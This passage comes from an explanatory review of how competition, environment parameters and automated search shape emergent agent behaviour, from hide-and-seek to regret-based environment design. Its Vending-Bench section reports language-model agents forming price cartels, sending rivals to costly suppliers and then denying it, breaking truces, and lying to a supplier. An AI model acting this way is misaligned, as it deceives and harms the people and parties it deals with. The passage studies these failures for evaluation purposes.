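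where N is the number of visits to that state so far. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so the agent has a reason to move on.

The result depended heavily on what the program counted as a state. When it recorded only the boxes' positions, a single agent learned to navigate and kept moving boxes to new places. When it also recorded the boxes' rotation and velocity, or everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents moved around less and moved the boxes much less.

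One likely reason is that new states became too easy to reach. The program divided each measurement into 30 bins, so two coordinates gave 900 combinations and five measurements gave 24.3 million. With that many combinations, an agent can reach a new state by only nudging a box. A more sophisticated method, which rewards an agent for situations that a second network predicts badly, did only slightly better with the full set of observations.

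With exploration rewards, the designer has to decide in advance which differences are interesting, which can exclude behaviour nobody anticipated. In hide-and-seek, the opponent's behaviour largely determines which differences matter. A hider gains reward by moving a box to a new position if this keeps a seeker out, but not by rotating it in a way that has no effect on the game.

The researchers also judged that people could interpret the competing agents' behaviour much more easily. OpenAI contrasts these agents' shelters with the "seemingly undirected" movements of the exploring agents. This comparison favours hide-and-seek somewhat, because people already know the game and recognise a shelter, while the exploring agents have no goal that would make their movements look purposeful. The amount of movement is also a crude measure, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a proxy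 for meaningful interaction. The experiment shows that counting states worked badly in this environment, but not that competition always finds more unanticipated solutions than exploration.

### The cost of the experiment and its limits

Competition produced these strategies very slowly, over 380 million episodes of 240 steps each, or about 91 billion time steps. Baker and colleagues think the agents needed so much experience because the rewards were not directly aligned with the resulting behaviour. A hider gets no reward for putting down the first box of a fort, only for being out of sight later.

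Competition was only one of the conditions the agents needed to develop new strategies. Training also had to be on a large scale, and runs that processed less data in each update never reached ramp defence. During training, a second network estimated future rewards using information about the whole play area, including objects hidden from the agents. When the researchers restricted this network to what the agents could see, training with the same computing budget never got past ramp use. Less varied layouts also led to fewer stages.

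Baker and colleagues describe the strategy space as inherently bounded, and think the arms race will probably not go beyond the six stages in the current environment. Once the hiders have locked every box and ramp, the seekers have nothing left to move. Opponents can set each other new tasks only while the environment still has unused possibilities, so a designer who wants a longer sequence has to add objects or rules. Two opponents can also cycle through the same strategies without either improving, as in rock, paper, scissors.

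### Language models running rival businesses

Language-model agents start with a great deal of general knowledge, so they can compete without millions of practice games. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can by running a vending machine. The model looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with customers. A simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. In the Vending-Bench Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can collaborate and trade, but each model gets its own score.

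As in hide-and-seek, each agent's decisions change the problem its rivals face. But the weights stay fixed during the game, so the models adapt only by using what they read and write, such as emails, sales figures and notes.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, competed with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 at running vending machines. Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel, according to Inc., proposing $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3 for water. It congratulated itself when the price of water rose to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. It sold snacks at a considerable markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

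A later series between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 shows more clearly how agents respond to each other's moves. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a bottled drink that cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5, although Sol had broken the agreement first.

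Such an agreement is unstable because each member can earn more by breaking it. At $2.15, the profit on a bottle is 65 cents, so three machines that share N sales equally each earn about 0.22N dollars. A machine that charges a cent less and takes every customer earns 0.64N, almost three times as much. The others then have a reason to match its price, and once they do, all three earn about 0.21N. Here the cycle took a couple of days and ended almost where it had started, whereas the hide-and-seek agents went on to new strategies.

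Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offering discounts if they kept retail prices at a level that suited it and threatening a price war if they refused.

These strategies did not necessarily help the models win. Opus 5 gave customers only $8.54 in refunds across the six games, while Sol gave $655 and still won. In hide-and-seek, training gradually reinforced strategies that earned more reward, so those that persisted had usually been useful. Models are not trained during an Arena game, so a model can try to form a cartel or ignore refund requests because it wrongly expects this to help.

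### Which behaviour came from competition

The solo version of Vending-Bench is a rough control because it has the same business but no rival agents. Some of the misconduct occurs there too. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a solo run in which Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the reduced figures were its previous distributor's prices. Competition with other agents can't explain that lie, but price cartels and broken truces do require rivals.

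The same three models then played four Arena games, and none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, a sharp change from Opus 5. Competition still reduced all three models' profits. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 in the Arena, 27 per cent less than the $14,428 it averaged alone. Opus 5.5 earned 12 per cent less in the Arena than alone, and Grok 4.7 25 per cent less.

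Two earlier reports also show changes between models. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to initiate price collusion. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate that competitor's prices.

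The same environment produced cartels with some models and none with others. But the opponents changed as well, and a cartel needs at least two members that will collude. A model that never colludes might reject every offer, or it might not have met a rival that made one it would accept. Testing each new model against the same set of opponents would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What the instructions suggested

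The hide-and-seek agents had no written instructions and received no reward specifically for forts, ramps or surfing. It is harder to tell which strategies the models in the Arena came up with unprompted. In its published instructions for Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely" on its final bank balance. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes a stronger instruction, to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the balance. Either wording encourages a model to put profit before fairness to its rivals.

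Andon Labs expected price wars. Its description of the Arena also explicitly allows trade and collaboration, so the designers invited agents to sell stock to competitors. Price fixing is a less clear case because the description does not mention it, although it is an obvious form of collaboration for sellers that care only about profit. Sending rivals to expensive suppliers goes further beyond the description, as does breaking a truce and then reporting a rival for the same thing. Opus 5 also planned to install a second machine, which conflicts with its task of running one.

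These ideas were already familiar, unlike box surfing, which was new to OpenAI's researchers. Price-fixing is a well-known crime, and Opus 5 at one point recognised that it could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. The Arena showed that agents were inclined to use a known strategy when it was profitable. After the first cartels, evaluators could expect more, so by the end of September 2026 the absence of collusion was arguably the more surprising result.

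Price-fixing has also appeared in a much smaller environment. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes auctions with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds, in which language models played every part and could send each other messages. The sellers used them to agree on minimum prices. The post calls these cartels spontaneous and reports them for all the models tested. A forum post is weaker evidence than a controlled study, but this one suggests that price-fixing doesn't require a long simulated year, and that a way to communicate and a shared interest in high prices may be enough.

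Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) want to go much further in this direction. In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, they welcome unpredictability and argue that simulations with fixed tasks and narrow measures suppress new behaviour, and that language-model agents should evolve together with their environments. Their paper argues for this approach but does not test it experimentally. If evaluators adopted it, they would find it difficult to tell whether a new strategy reflects the agent or its circumstances, because the opponents and the environment would both keep changing. The Arena already has this problem, even though only its opponents change.

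The models in the Opus 5 series also knew that they were in a simulation. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the results for that reason. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers regard the benchmark as a source of individual observations, too limited to rank models confidently by trustworthiness.

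## How environment parameters open and close solutions

An agent competing with an opponent can only use strategies that the environment's parameters allow. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, hiders could stop seekers from surfing on boxes by locking every box, but small teams often ran out of time. A longer preparation phase might have solved this without changing the rules. Designers often choose such parameters for convenience, but any of them can make a solution possible or impossible.

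The settings fall into six groups. The table shows what each would change in the room with a box, a ramp and a wall.

| Group | Example in the room | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | Friction, gravity, mass of the box | How much force it takes to move, lift or stop an object |
| Object number and shape | A second box, a longer ramp | What the agent can stack, block or bridge |
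| Layout | Position of the wall, a doorway | Which objects the agent can bring together, and which fixed surfaces it can build against |
| Time | Length of the run | How many steps a solution can have |
| Penalties | Points lost for touching the wall | Which of the possible solutions are worth using |
| Degree of randomisation | Box in a new place every run | Whether the agent can succeed by repeating one fixed sequence |

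Penalties and randomisation do not change the environment's physics. They matter most for agents that learn by practice, because they affect which solutions those agents find and keep.

### Box surfing as a worked example

Box surfing shows how a parameter differs from a rule. The masses and forces below are illustrative, not taken from the hide-and-seek simulation.

Suppose an agent of mass M stands on a box of mass m and holds on to it, so that the two move as one body. Their combined weight is (M + m)g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Friction with the floor can resist a sideways push of up to μ times that weight, where μ is the coefficient of friction. An outside force F therefore gets them moving only if

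F > μ(M + m)g.

With M = 10 kg, m = 20 kg and g = 9.8 m/s², the threshold is 88 newtons at μ = 0.3 and 147 newtons at μ = 0.5. Above the threshold, the acceleration is

a = F / (M + m) − μg.

Starting from rest, an agent pushing with 150 newtons covers five metres in about two seconds on the floor with μ = 0.3 and in ten seconds on the floor with μ = 0.5. If it can push with only 120 newtons, it can surf on the smoother floor but not on the rougher one.

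All this depends on F coming from outside. In hide-and-seek it effectively did, because, as Baker and colleagues explain, the movement action applied a force to the agent whether or not it was on the ground. A real person standing on a box can push only against the box. If their feet push it backwards with force F, it pushes them forwards with the same force, and their grip ties the two together. The forces cancel, which leaves a net push of zero, and zero is not greater than μ(M + m)g for any value of μ. Even on perfect ice, the person and the box would stay where they were. (A person can shuffle a box along by jerking their weight about, but only because the floor's friction pushes back unevenly. That is a different motion from a steady glide.)

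Changing a parameter makes a solution more or less difficult, while changing a rule can remove it entirely. An agent with limited strength or time can't use a solution that is too difficult, but the solution can become usable again if circumstances change. For example, if a designer raises the friction to stop surfing, it may return when an agent finds a lighter box. Higher friction also makes it harder for the hiders to push boxes into place for a fort. Allowing agents to push only while standing on the floor would remove surfing without affecting fort building.

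### Taking away walls and variety

Baker and colleagues trained hide-and-seek agents in seven versions of the game with progressively less variation, and counted how many of the six stages of strategy appeared in each. All versions used the same amount of data per training update.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
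| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

With random walls, the agents reached all six stages even when every team had one member and every game had seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of varying size reached four stages, and one-member teams reached only two. In two of the three versions that stopped at two stages, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as movable shields.

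Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that randomisation helps new strategies appear, even though it gives the agents a wider range of situations to learn. Tool use is hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions raises the reward. Variety probably helps because some random layouts make those actions easier to find. If a hider starts beside a room with a single doorway, pushing one box once may be enough to shut the seekers out.

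Removing the walls makes the games more alike, but it also takes away surfaces that hiders can use as part of a fort. A single hider in an empty area has to build every side of its shelter from boxes. The simpler version of the game suggests that walls matter in themselves, because agents still reached ramp defence even though only the doors moved and the interior walls stayed fixed. A version of the main game with fixed walls would separate the two effects better.

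Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock, could also drastically increase the training needed.

### How large a fort the hiders would build

In a game with moving food, a solution became harder and then disappeared. Three hiders and two seekers played in an open area with eight elongated boxes. One piece of food appeared somewhere in a central square. When a hider ate it, another appeared elsewhere in the square, so a fort had to enclose the whole square to protect the food supply.

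When the square's sides were 1/6 as long as those of the play area, the hiders learned to enclose it after about 15 billion training samples. At 1/5, they needed about 45 billion. At 1/4, they ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves.

These fractions refer to the length of a side, so the squares covered about 2.8, 4 and 6.3 per cent of the play area. Making the sides 20 per cent longer tripled the training needed, and making them another 25 per cent longer eliminated the behaviour. A designer who had tried only the largest square would have seen no sign that these agents could build a fort on demand.

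The experiment does not show why the large fort never appeared. Eight boxes may have been too few to enclose the square in time, or the agents may have missed an arrangement that works. A designer can check this by writing a script to place the boxes. If the script encloses the square in time, the agents missed a possible solution.

Penalties had a milder effect in the food protection game, where hiders trapped the seekers in a corner. The standard version took away a point when a hider went too close to a wall after the preparation phase, and the trapping strategy appeared after about 70 billion samples. Without the penalty, the strategy took half as long to appear, and one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the strategy took twice as long, perhaps because the hiders also had to learn to stay near the centre and push the seekers with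 a box.

Sometimes a penalty is all that prevents agents from using a strategy. According to Packt Hub, when the main game had no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders would in rare cases take a box and run away with it endlessly. The physics allowed this, and a hider that is far enough away is hard to see.

### Changing the world so the old solution fails

The hide-and-seek variations show which strategies appear under different settings, but an agent can often keep using its old method after a small change. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) presents pairs of tasks designed to prevent this. Its testbed uses a research version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. The testbed combines five kinds of physical problem (a single force, several forces, rolling, falling and sliding) with eight alterations to the world, which gives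 40 pairs.

For each pair, the designers first built an altered task that an agent could solve only by working with the alteration. The alteration had to affect at least one of three phases of the solution: the immediate effect of the shot, the movements that follow, or the contact that destroys the pig. In one rolling task, for example, inverted gravity makes a ball roll up a ramp. The designers then removed the alteration and adjusted the scene to make a normal task whose solution followed a different sequence of physical interactions from the shot to the pig. Software produced 350 variations of each task by moving objects and adding distractions while preserving the planned solution.

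The learning agents were trained on the normal task. In each trial they played between 1 and 40 normal tasks and then 40 altered ones. The table gives the percentage of altered tasks passed, averaged over the five kinds of problem. It counts only the last two of four altered tasks for people and the last 20 of 40 for agents. "Fixed" is a reinforcement-learning agent, DQN, that stopped learning after training. "Adapting" is the same agent with an added component for adjusting to changed worlds.

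| Alteration | People | Fixed | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 95 | 65 | 79 |
| A fan blows objects sideways | 85 | 6 | 73 |
| An existing updraught gets stronger | 78 | 7 | 56 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 75 |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravity points upwards | 92 | 0 | 1 |
| The updraught becomes a downdraught | 78 | 7 | 45 |
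| A storm starts after the first bird | 76 | 27 | 21 |

The fixed agent passed most tasks only when the alteration was a change of colour. The adapting agent recovered well from fans and magnets, and did better than people with the magnets, though it had ten times as many altered tasks to practise on. The researchers also told the learning agents when the alteration began, whereas the 47 volunteers had to notice it themselves, which they usually did on the first altered task.

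The agents scored near zero with the moved slingshot and upward gravity because they aimed with a ready-made trajectory planner that worked only for the normal arrangement. With gravity inverted, the best of the 11 programs was the one that fired at random, with a pass rate of 3 per cent. When an agent never produces a new solution, the limit may be in a tool the designer supplied, as it was here. Such a limit can make a change that people find easy look impossible.

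NovPhy also shows that the distinction between parameters and rules is not always clear. Magnetism is a new rule, while a stronger updraught is a new value for an existing setting. Inverting gravity changes only the sign of a number, but it makes every loose object fall the opposite way, so for an agent it is much more like a new rule.

The pairs give good evidence of adaptation because an agent can't pass the altered task by repeating the solution planned for the normal one. They give less evidence of unanticipated behaviour because the designers knew a solution to every task, and the game records a pass whenever all the pigs are gone, whatever destroyed them. An evaluator could look for unanticipated solutions by comparing the path of each winning shot with the planned one.

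### Two versions of the same robot

Designers can also change what agents do without meaning to. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) compares the OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control Suite versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task is to hop forwards. Both are widely used and run on the same physics engine, and researchers commonly treat them as versions of the same problem.

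The DeepMind and Gym versions differ in three main ways. DeepMind's robot has an extra joint in its torso. DeepMind's reward at each step always lies between 0 and 1, while Gym adds bonuses for staying upright and for speed, then subtracts a small penalty for effort. Gym ends the run when the robot falls over, while DeepMind's version leaves it on the ground with no reward until the run reaches 1,000 steps.

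Voelcker and colleagues trained several learning algorithms on both the Gym and DeepMind versions, with 30 repetitions each. An algorithm called SAC solved the Gym version but did poorly on DeepMind's. Two others, MBPO and ALM, which also learn to predict the environment, matched or beat SAC in Gym but earned no reward in DeepMind's version. A researcher would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which algorithm to use, depending on the version.

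The Gym version ends a run after a fall. When only this rule was removed, MBPO got worse, but SAC and ALM earned about as much reward as before. The rule therefore explains part of MBPO's failure and little of ALM's. Other differences between the versions, alone or together, must explain the rest.

The behaviour of a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, changed in a way that a score would not reveal. DIAYN gets no reward for hopping and instead learns a set of "skills" that a second network can tell apart. Its inventors had tested it in the Gym version, where it learned a variety of dynamic movements. In DeepMind's version, Voelcker and colleagues found that the robot moved straight into a different static pose for each skill and held it. Still poses are easy to tell apart, and falling over no longer ended the run. An evaluator who saw only the Gym results might conclude that the algorithm is good at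 inventing movements, when much of the variety came from Gym's rule that a fall ends the run.

Changing an environment doesn't always change how agents rank. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests language-model agents at a computer's command line. After repairs, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order), possibly because the repairs removed obstacles for all the agents. The two Hoppers, by contrast, differ in body, reward and how episodes end.

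Computing resources are environment parameters too, though designers may overlook them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that resource settings can change coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between leading models. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises the experiment, which ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings and found a gap of 6 points between the tightest and the most generous. Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mainly prevented spurious crashes. Increasing them further helped agents solve problems they could not solve before. For example, an agent can load a large data set into memory only if enough memory is available.

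Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits on time, processors and memory by first running the tasks with a lot of headroom, then choosing settings that did not affect the final results. This is sensible for comparing models. An evaluator hoping for unforeseen solutions should also keep the transcripts from the runs with headroom, because tighter limits can eliminate a method without changing the average score.

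### When the simulator's errors become solutions

Every physics simulation has a time step, a parameter the real world lacks. The program calculates where everything is, jumps ahead by a fraction of a second and calculates again. Errors in these jumps are usually too small to matter, but a search for high scores can find movements that make them large.

Lehman and colleagues describe an example from the 1990s, when Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. This worked for ordinary movements, but errors built up in fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

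A weight on a spring shows why fast movements are the problem. If the weight swings at ω radians per second and the time step is h seconds, Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

1 + (ωh)².

A real spring would gain nothing. With a step of 0.01 seconds, a slow swing of 2 radians per second gains about 4 per cent in a second. A swing ten times as fast ends the second with about 50 times the energy it started with. Halving the time step cuts this to about seven times. (These numbers illustrate the method and are not from Sims's simulator.)

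In a later case, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With long time steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out again. These pushes added energy that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Evolution could therefore change the time step, which the researchers had meant to control, by changing the robot's body. The researchers fixed the problem by increasing damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator calculated the time step.

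In 1997, Robert Feldt ran into a different numerical limit while evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier with a cable attached to two drums. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force that would have put enormous stress on a real aircraft. The number was too large for the computer to store, so it rolled over to zero, which the scorer counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

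Shortening the time step is a simple test for some of these exploits. If halving the step slows the twitching swimmers, their speed came from the simulator. The test would miss Feldt's solution, because the fault lay in the size of the number. It would also miss box surfing, because the simulation applied the designers' movement rule correctly and the fault was in the rule.

### Sweeping the parameters

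Both kinds of fault are easier to find with a parameter sweep, in which the designer repeats a test across a range of values and records where a behaviour appears. For box surfing, the designer might vary friction, box weight and time limit, and count the runs in which a box travels more than a metre with an agent on top. The seekers' score would not be enough, since it doesn't distinguish surfing from climbing a ramp.

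The designer also has to decide whether to retrain the agent at each setting. Testing one trained agent at every setting takes little compute and shows whether its method still works. Baker and colleagues found in a small test of this kind that their agents coped with slightly more hiders, ramps or boxes than they had met in training. Retraining takes far more compute, but it shows whether the environment still leads agents to the behaviour, as in the experiments with walls and food.

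Each setting needs several runs. If a behaviour appears in 30 per cent of runs, three runs will miss it about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), while ten will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time.

The easiest sweep changes one parameter at a time and holds the others at their usual values. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) acknowledges that this method is appealing because any change in the result must come from the parameter that moved. But the method misses solutions that need two changes at once. The table gives the force, in newtons, that a 10 kg agent needs for box surfing.

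| Friction | 10 kg box | 20 kg box | 30 kg box |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.3 | 59 | 88 | 118 |
| μ = 0.4 | 78 | 118 | 157 |
| μ = 0.5 | 98 | 147 | 196 |

Suppose the agent can push with 75 newtons and the usual setting is the one in the middle. With low friction and a light box together, the agent needs 59 newtons to surf, so it can do so easily. A designer who changed one parameter at a time would wrongly conclude that surfing is impossible within these ranges, because the agent would need 88 or 147 newtons when only the friction changes, and 78 or 157 when only the box changes.

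The formula multiplies friction by weight, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods for valuing investments, makes the same point about price times quantity. In a real example from hide-and-seek, reducing teams to one agent made no difference on its own, removing only the walls eliminated two stages, and doing both eliminated four. A designer who changed one setting at a time would have concluded that team size didn't matter.

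The problem grows with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with three values each have 59,049 combinations, and a sweep that changes one parameter at a time tries 21 of them. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model, calls the region such a sweep explores a "hypercross" because it consists of lines through one central point. Even the largest ball that fits around that point fills only a quarter of one per cent of a ten-dimensional cube, so almost all the space is in the corners.

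Testing every combination of parameter settings is rarely practical. A common compromise is the Morris method, which starts from a random setting, changes each parameter once in turn, and then repeats this from other random settings. With p parameters and r repetitions, it needs r(p + 1) tests. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that the average size of a parameter's effect shows how much it matters overall. If the effect varies a lot between starting points, the parameter either interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect of its own, such as a threshold. The method doesn't show which, but designers can use it to choose which parameters to study more closely.

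For six parameters and ten repetitions, the Morris method needs 70 tests, compared with 729 for every combination of three values per parameter. If each test means training agents from scratch for 34 hours, the time it took to reach ramp defence in hide-and-seek, 70 runs one after another would take about 99 days, and 729 would take almost three years.

Cherep and colleagues want evaluators to apply controlled variation to language-model agents as well. Their framework intercepts web pages and alters details such as prices and ratings before the agent sees them. In a shopping test, leading agents were far more sensitive than people to every factor the researchers changed. These agents don't need retraining for each setting, so testing many settings takes much less compute than it did in hide-and-seek.

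A behaviour that survives a broad sweep is robust, but it may still be illegitimate. Box surfing would appear on any floor smooth enough for the agent's strength, because the faulty rule is the same everywhere. A legitimate behaviour can also depend on particular settings, as the hiders' fort around the food does. The most useful evidence is how a behaviour changes as the settings change. Surfing that fades gradually as friction rises is following the simulated physics, whereas a landing score that jumps to perfect above a certain force suggests a fault in the calculation. Such faults may appear only at extreme combinations of settings, which is another reason to test the corners. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* reports that varying all of a model's inputs together usually reveals errors in the model.

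## How software searches for revealing environments

Sweeping friction and box weight by hand can't show a designer much about possibilities they never considered, because they chose the parameters, the ranges and which behaviour to count. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) similarly criticise language model benchmarks for staying within predefined categories and missing the "unknown unknowns".

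Software can try far more candidates than a person can, but it needs a way to decide which to keep. Some programs look for environments that the agent handles badly. Others look for environments or behaviours unlike those already found. A third kind keeps the environment fixed and trains many agents in it to see how many different things they learn to do.

### Searching by difficulty

The simplest program generates environments at random, but this rarely produces much structure, because randomly scattered blocks almost never form a maze. An alternative is to search for the environments in which the agent scores lowest, but those are environments that no agent could complete, such as a maze whose goal is walled in.

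Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, search for high regret instead. In an environment with parameters θ,

regret(θ) = U*(θ) − U(θ),

where U*(θ) is the best achievable score and U(θ) is the agent's score. Suppose a run in the room with the wall scores up to 100 points for getting across quickly and 0 for failing.

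| Room | Best achievable score | Agent's average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall, long ramp | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| High wall, ramp that reaches only if propped on the box | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Wall that reaches the ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Software searching for low scores would select the third room, which shows nothing about the agent, while software searching for high regret would select the second, where a good solution exists but the agent usually misses it.

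The difficulty is that nobody usually knows the best achievable score. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a method called PAIRED, which trains three neural networks together. One builds environments. The second, the "protagonist", is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the third, the "antagonist", is another agent on the builder's side. In the maze experiments, the builder places the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. Both agents play the finished maze several times, and the program calculates

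estimated regret = antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score.

If the antagonist scores 0, 80, 0 and 60 in the second room and the protagonist scores 0, 0, 40 and 0, the estimate is 80 − 10 = 70. Training rewards the builder and the antagonist for raising this number and the protagonist for lowering it. The builder gains nothing from an impossible room, since both agents score zero there.

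Maximising regret also leads the builder to start with easy problems. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes, while the antagonist earns 90 points in a short one and 60 in a long one. The short maze has the higher regret, so the builder chooses it until the protagonist learns to solve it. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and another called Maze in 18 per cent, although the builder had been given no description of a maze. Agents trained on the lowest-scoring environments solved Labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved Maze, and agents trained on random environments solved neither. In a second experiment, with a simulated hopping robot, the builder could push on the robot's joints. Once the researchers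 removed the limit on how hard it could push, a builder trained only to lower the agent's score made hopping impossible for the rest of training, while PAIRED's builder kept the task feasible.

These results show that regret produces good training environments. To use regret for evaluation, an evaluator would freeze the protagonist and let only the builder and the antagonist learn. The regret estimate would then be only as good as the antagonist. If the antagonist never discovers that it can prop the ramp on the box, the second room will have no higher estimated regret than the sealed one, and the search will miss the kind of solution an evaluator hopes to find. If the antagonist exploits a physics fault, the room will have high estimated regret even though the protagonist has missed nothing legitimate. That is still worth knowing, but it tells the evaluator about the room rather than the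 protagonist.

### The World Agent

*Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Everett et al., 2019) describes an earlier system that was built for evaluation from the start. Its "World Agent" searches for the layouts in which trained agents earn the least or the most reward. Everett and colleagues tested it on a single-agent racing game and a four-agent harvesting game in which resources grow back faster near other resources.

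Changing a race track pixel by pixel would be impractical, so the researchers first trained a neural network on 10,000 tracks to compress each one into ten numbers and rebuild a track from them. An evolutionary algorithm then searches over the ten numbers. It tries 21 settings at a time, runs the trained agent eight times on each resulting track, and bases the next batch on the best settings. The table gives reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

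| Game | Average over 1,000 random worlds | Worst world found | Best world found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Harvesting | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The racing agent performs well on average, but it consistently crashes on the worst track, which has many sharp corners. Another search algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, found fewer of the very bad tracks but needed only a fifth as many samples, so it would suit simulations that need a lot of computation.

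The World Agent searches for low reward rather than regret, so it could in principle settle on impossible worlds. The researchers limited this risk by replacing each generated track with the most similar one from the game's own track generator and by keeping the number of resources constant in the harvesting game. The racing result is therefore fairly convincing evidence of a weakness in the agent. The harvesting result is harder to interpret because the worst world spreads the resources out so that they grow back slowly, which would reduce any agent's harvest. Without an estimate of the best achievable score, it isn't clear how much of the drop from 0.61 to 0.05 is due to the agents' weaknesses.

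The same search can target any number that a program can calculate from a run. In one experiment, only one of the harvesting agents could fire a beam that removed others from the game for 25 steps. The researchers searched for worlds in which it never hit anyone, and these typically had walls around that agent. They then trained new agents only in such worlds and tested them in random ones. Conflict fell from 0.51 to 0.05, and the harvest was shared more equally, though the group collected less in total. Everett and colleagues explain that the agent never learned to associate firing with reward. An evaluator could instead search for worlds with the most firing, without knowing beforehand what those worlds would look like.

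### Searching by variety

A search for difficult environments tends to return many versions of the same difficulty. Novelty search, a method from evolutionary computing, ignores the score and favours whatever differs most from what the program has already seen. The designer chooses a description b(x) of each candidate x, which is a short list of measurements. The novelty score is the mean distance to the k most similar earlier candidates:

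novelty(x) = (1/k) × [d(b(x), b(y₁)) + … + d(b(x), b(yₖ))],

where y₁ to yₖ are those nearest neighbours and d is a measure of distance.

Suppose the description is only how far the agent moves the box, k is 2, and the box moved 0, 1 and 2 metres in three earlier runs. A run that moves it 6 metres has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 1, so its novelty is (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5. A run that moves it 1.5 metres scores only 0.5. A run in which the agent climbs on top of the box for the first time, without moving it, also scores 0.5, because the description doesn't include climbing.

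Novelty search on its own will happily collect useless oddities. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced, asks for quality as well. The designer picks two or more features and divides their possible values into a grid. The program then works as follows:

1. Create some random candidates, run them, and measure the features and quality of each.
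2. Store each candidate in the grid cell that matches its features.
3. Pick a stored candidate at random, copy it and change the copy at random.
4. Run the copy and measure its features and quality.
5. If its cell is empty or holds something worse, store the copy there. Return to step 3.

Candidates compete only with others in the same cell. If the features are how high the agent climbs and how long it touches the box, a slow climb over the box can survive alongside a fast run up the ramp. A search for the highest score alone would soon discard the slow climb.

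### Evolving whole worlds in Amorphous Fortress

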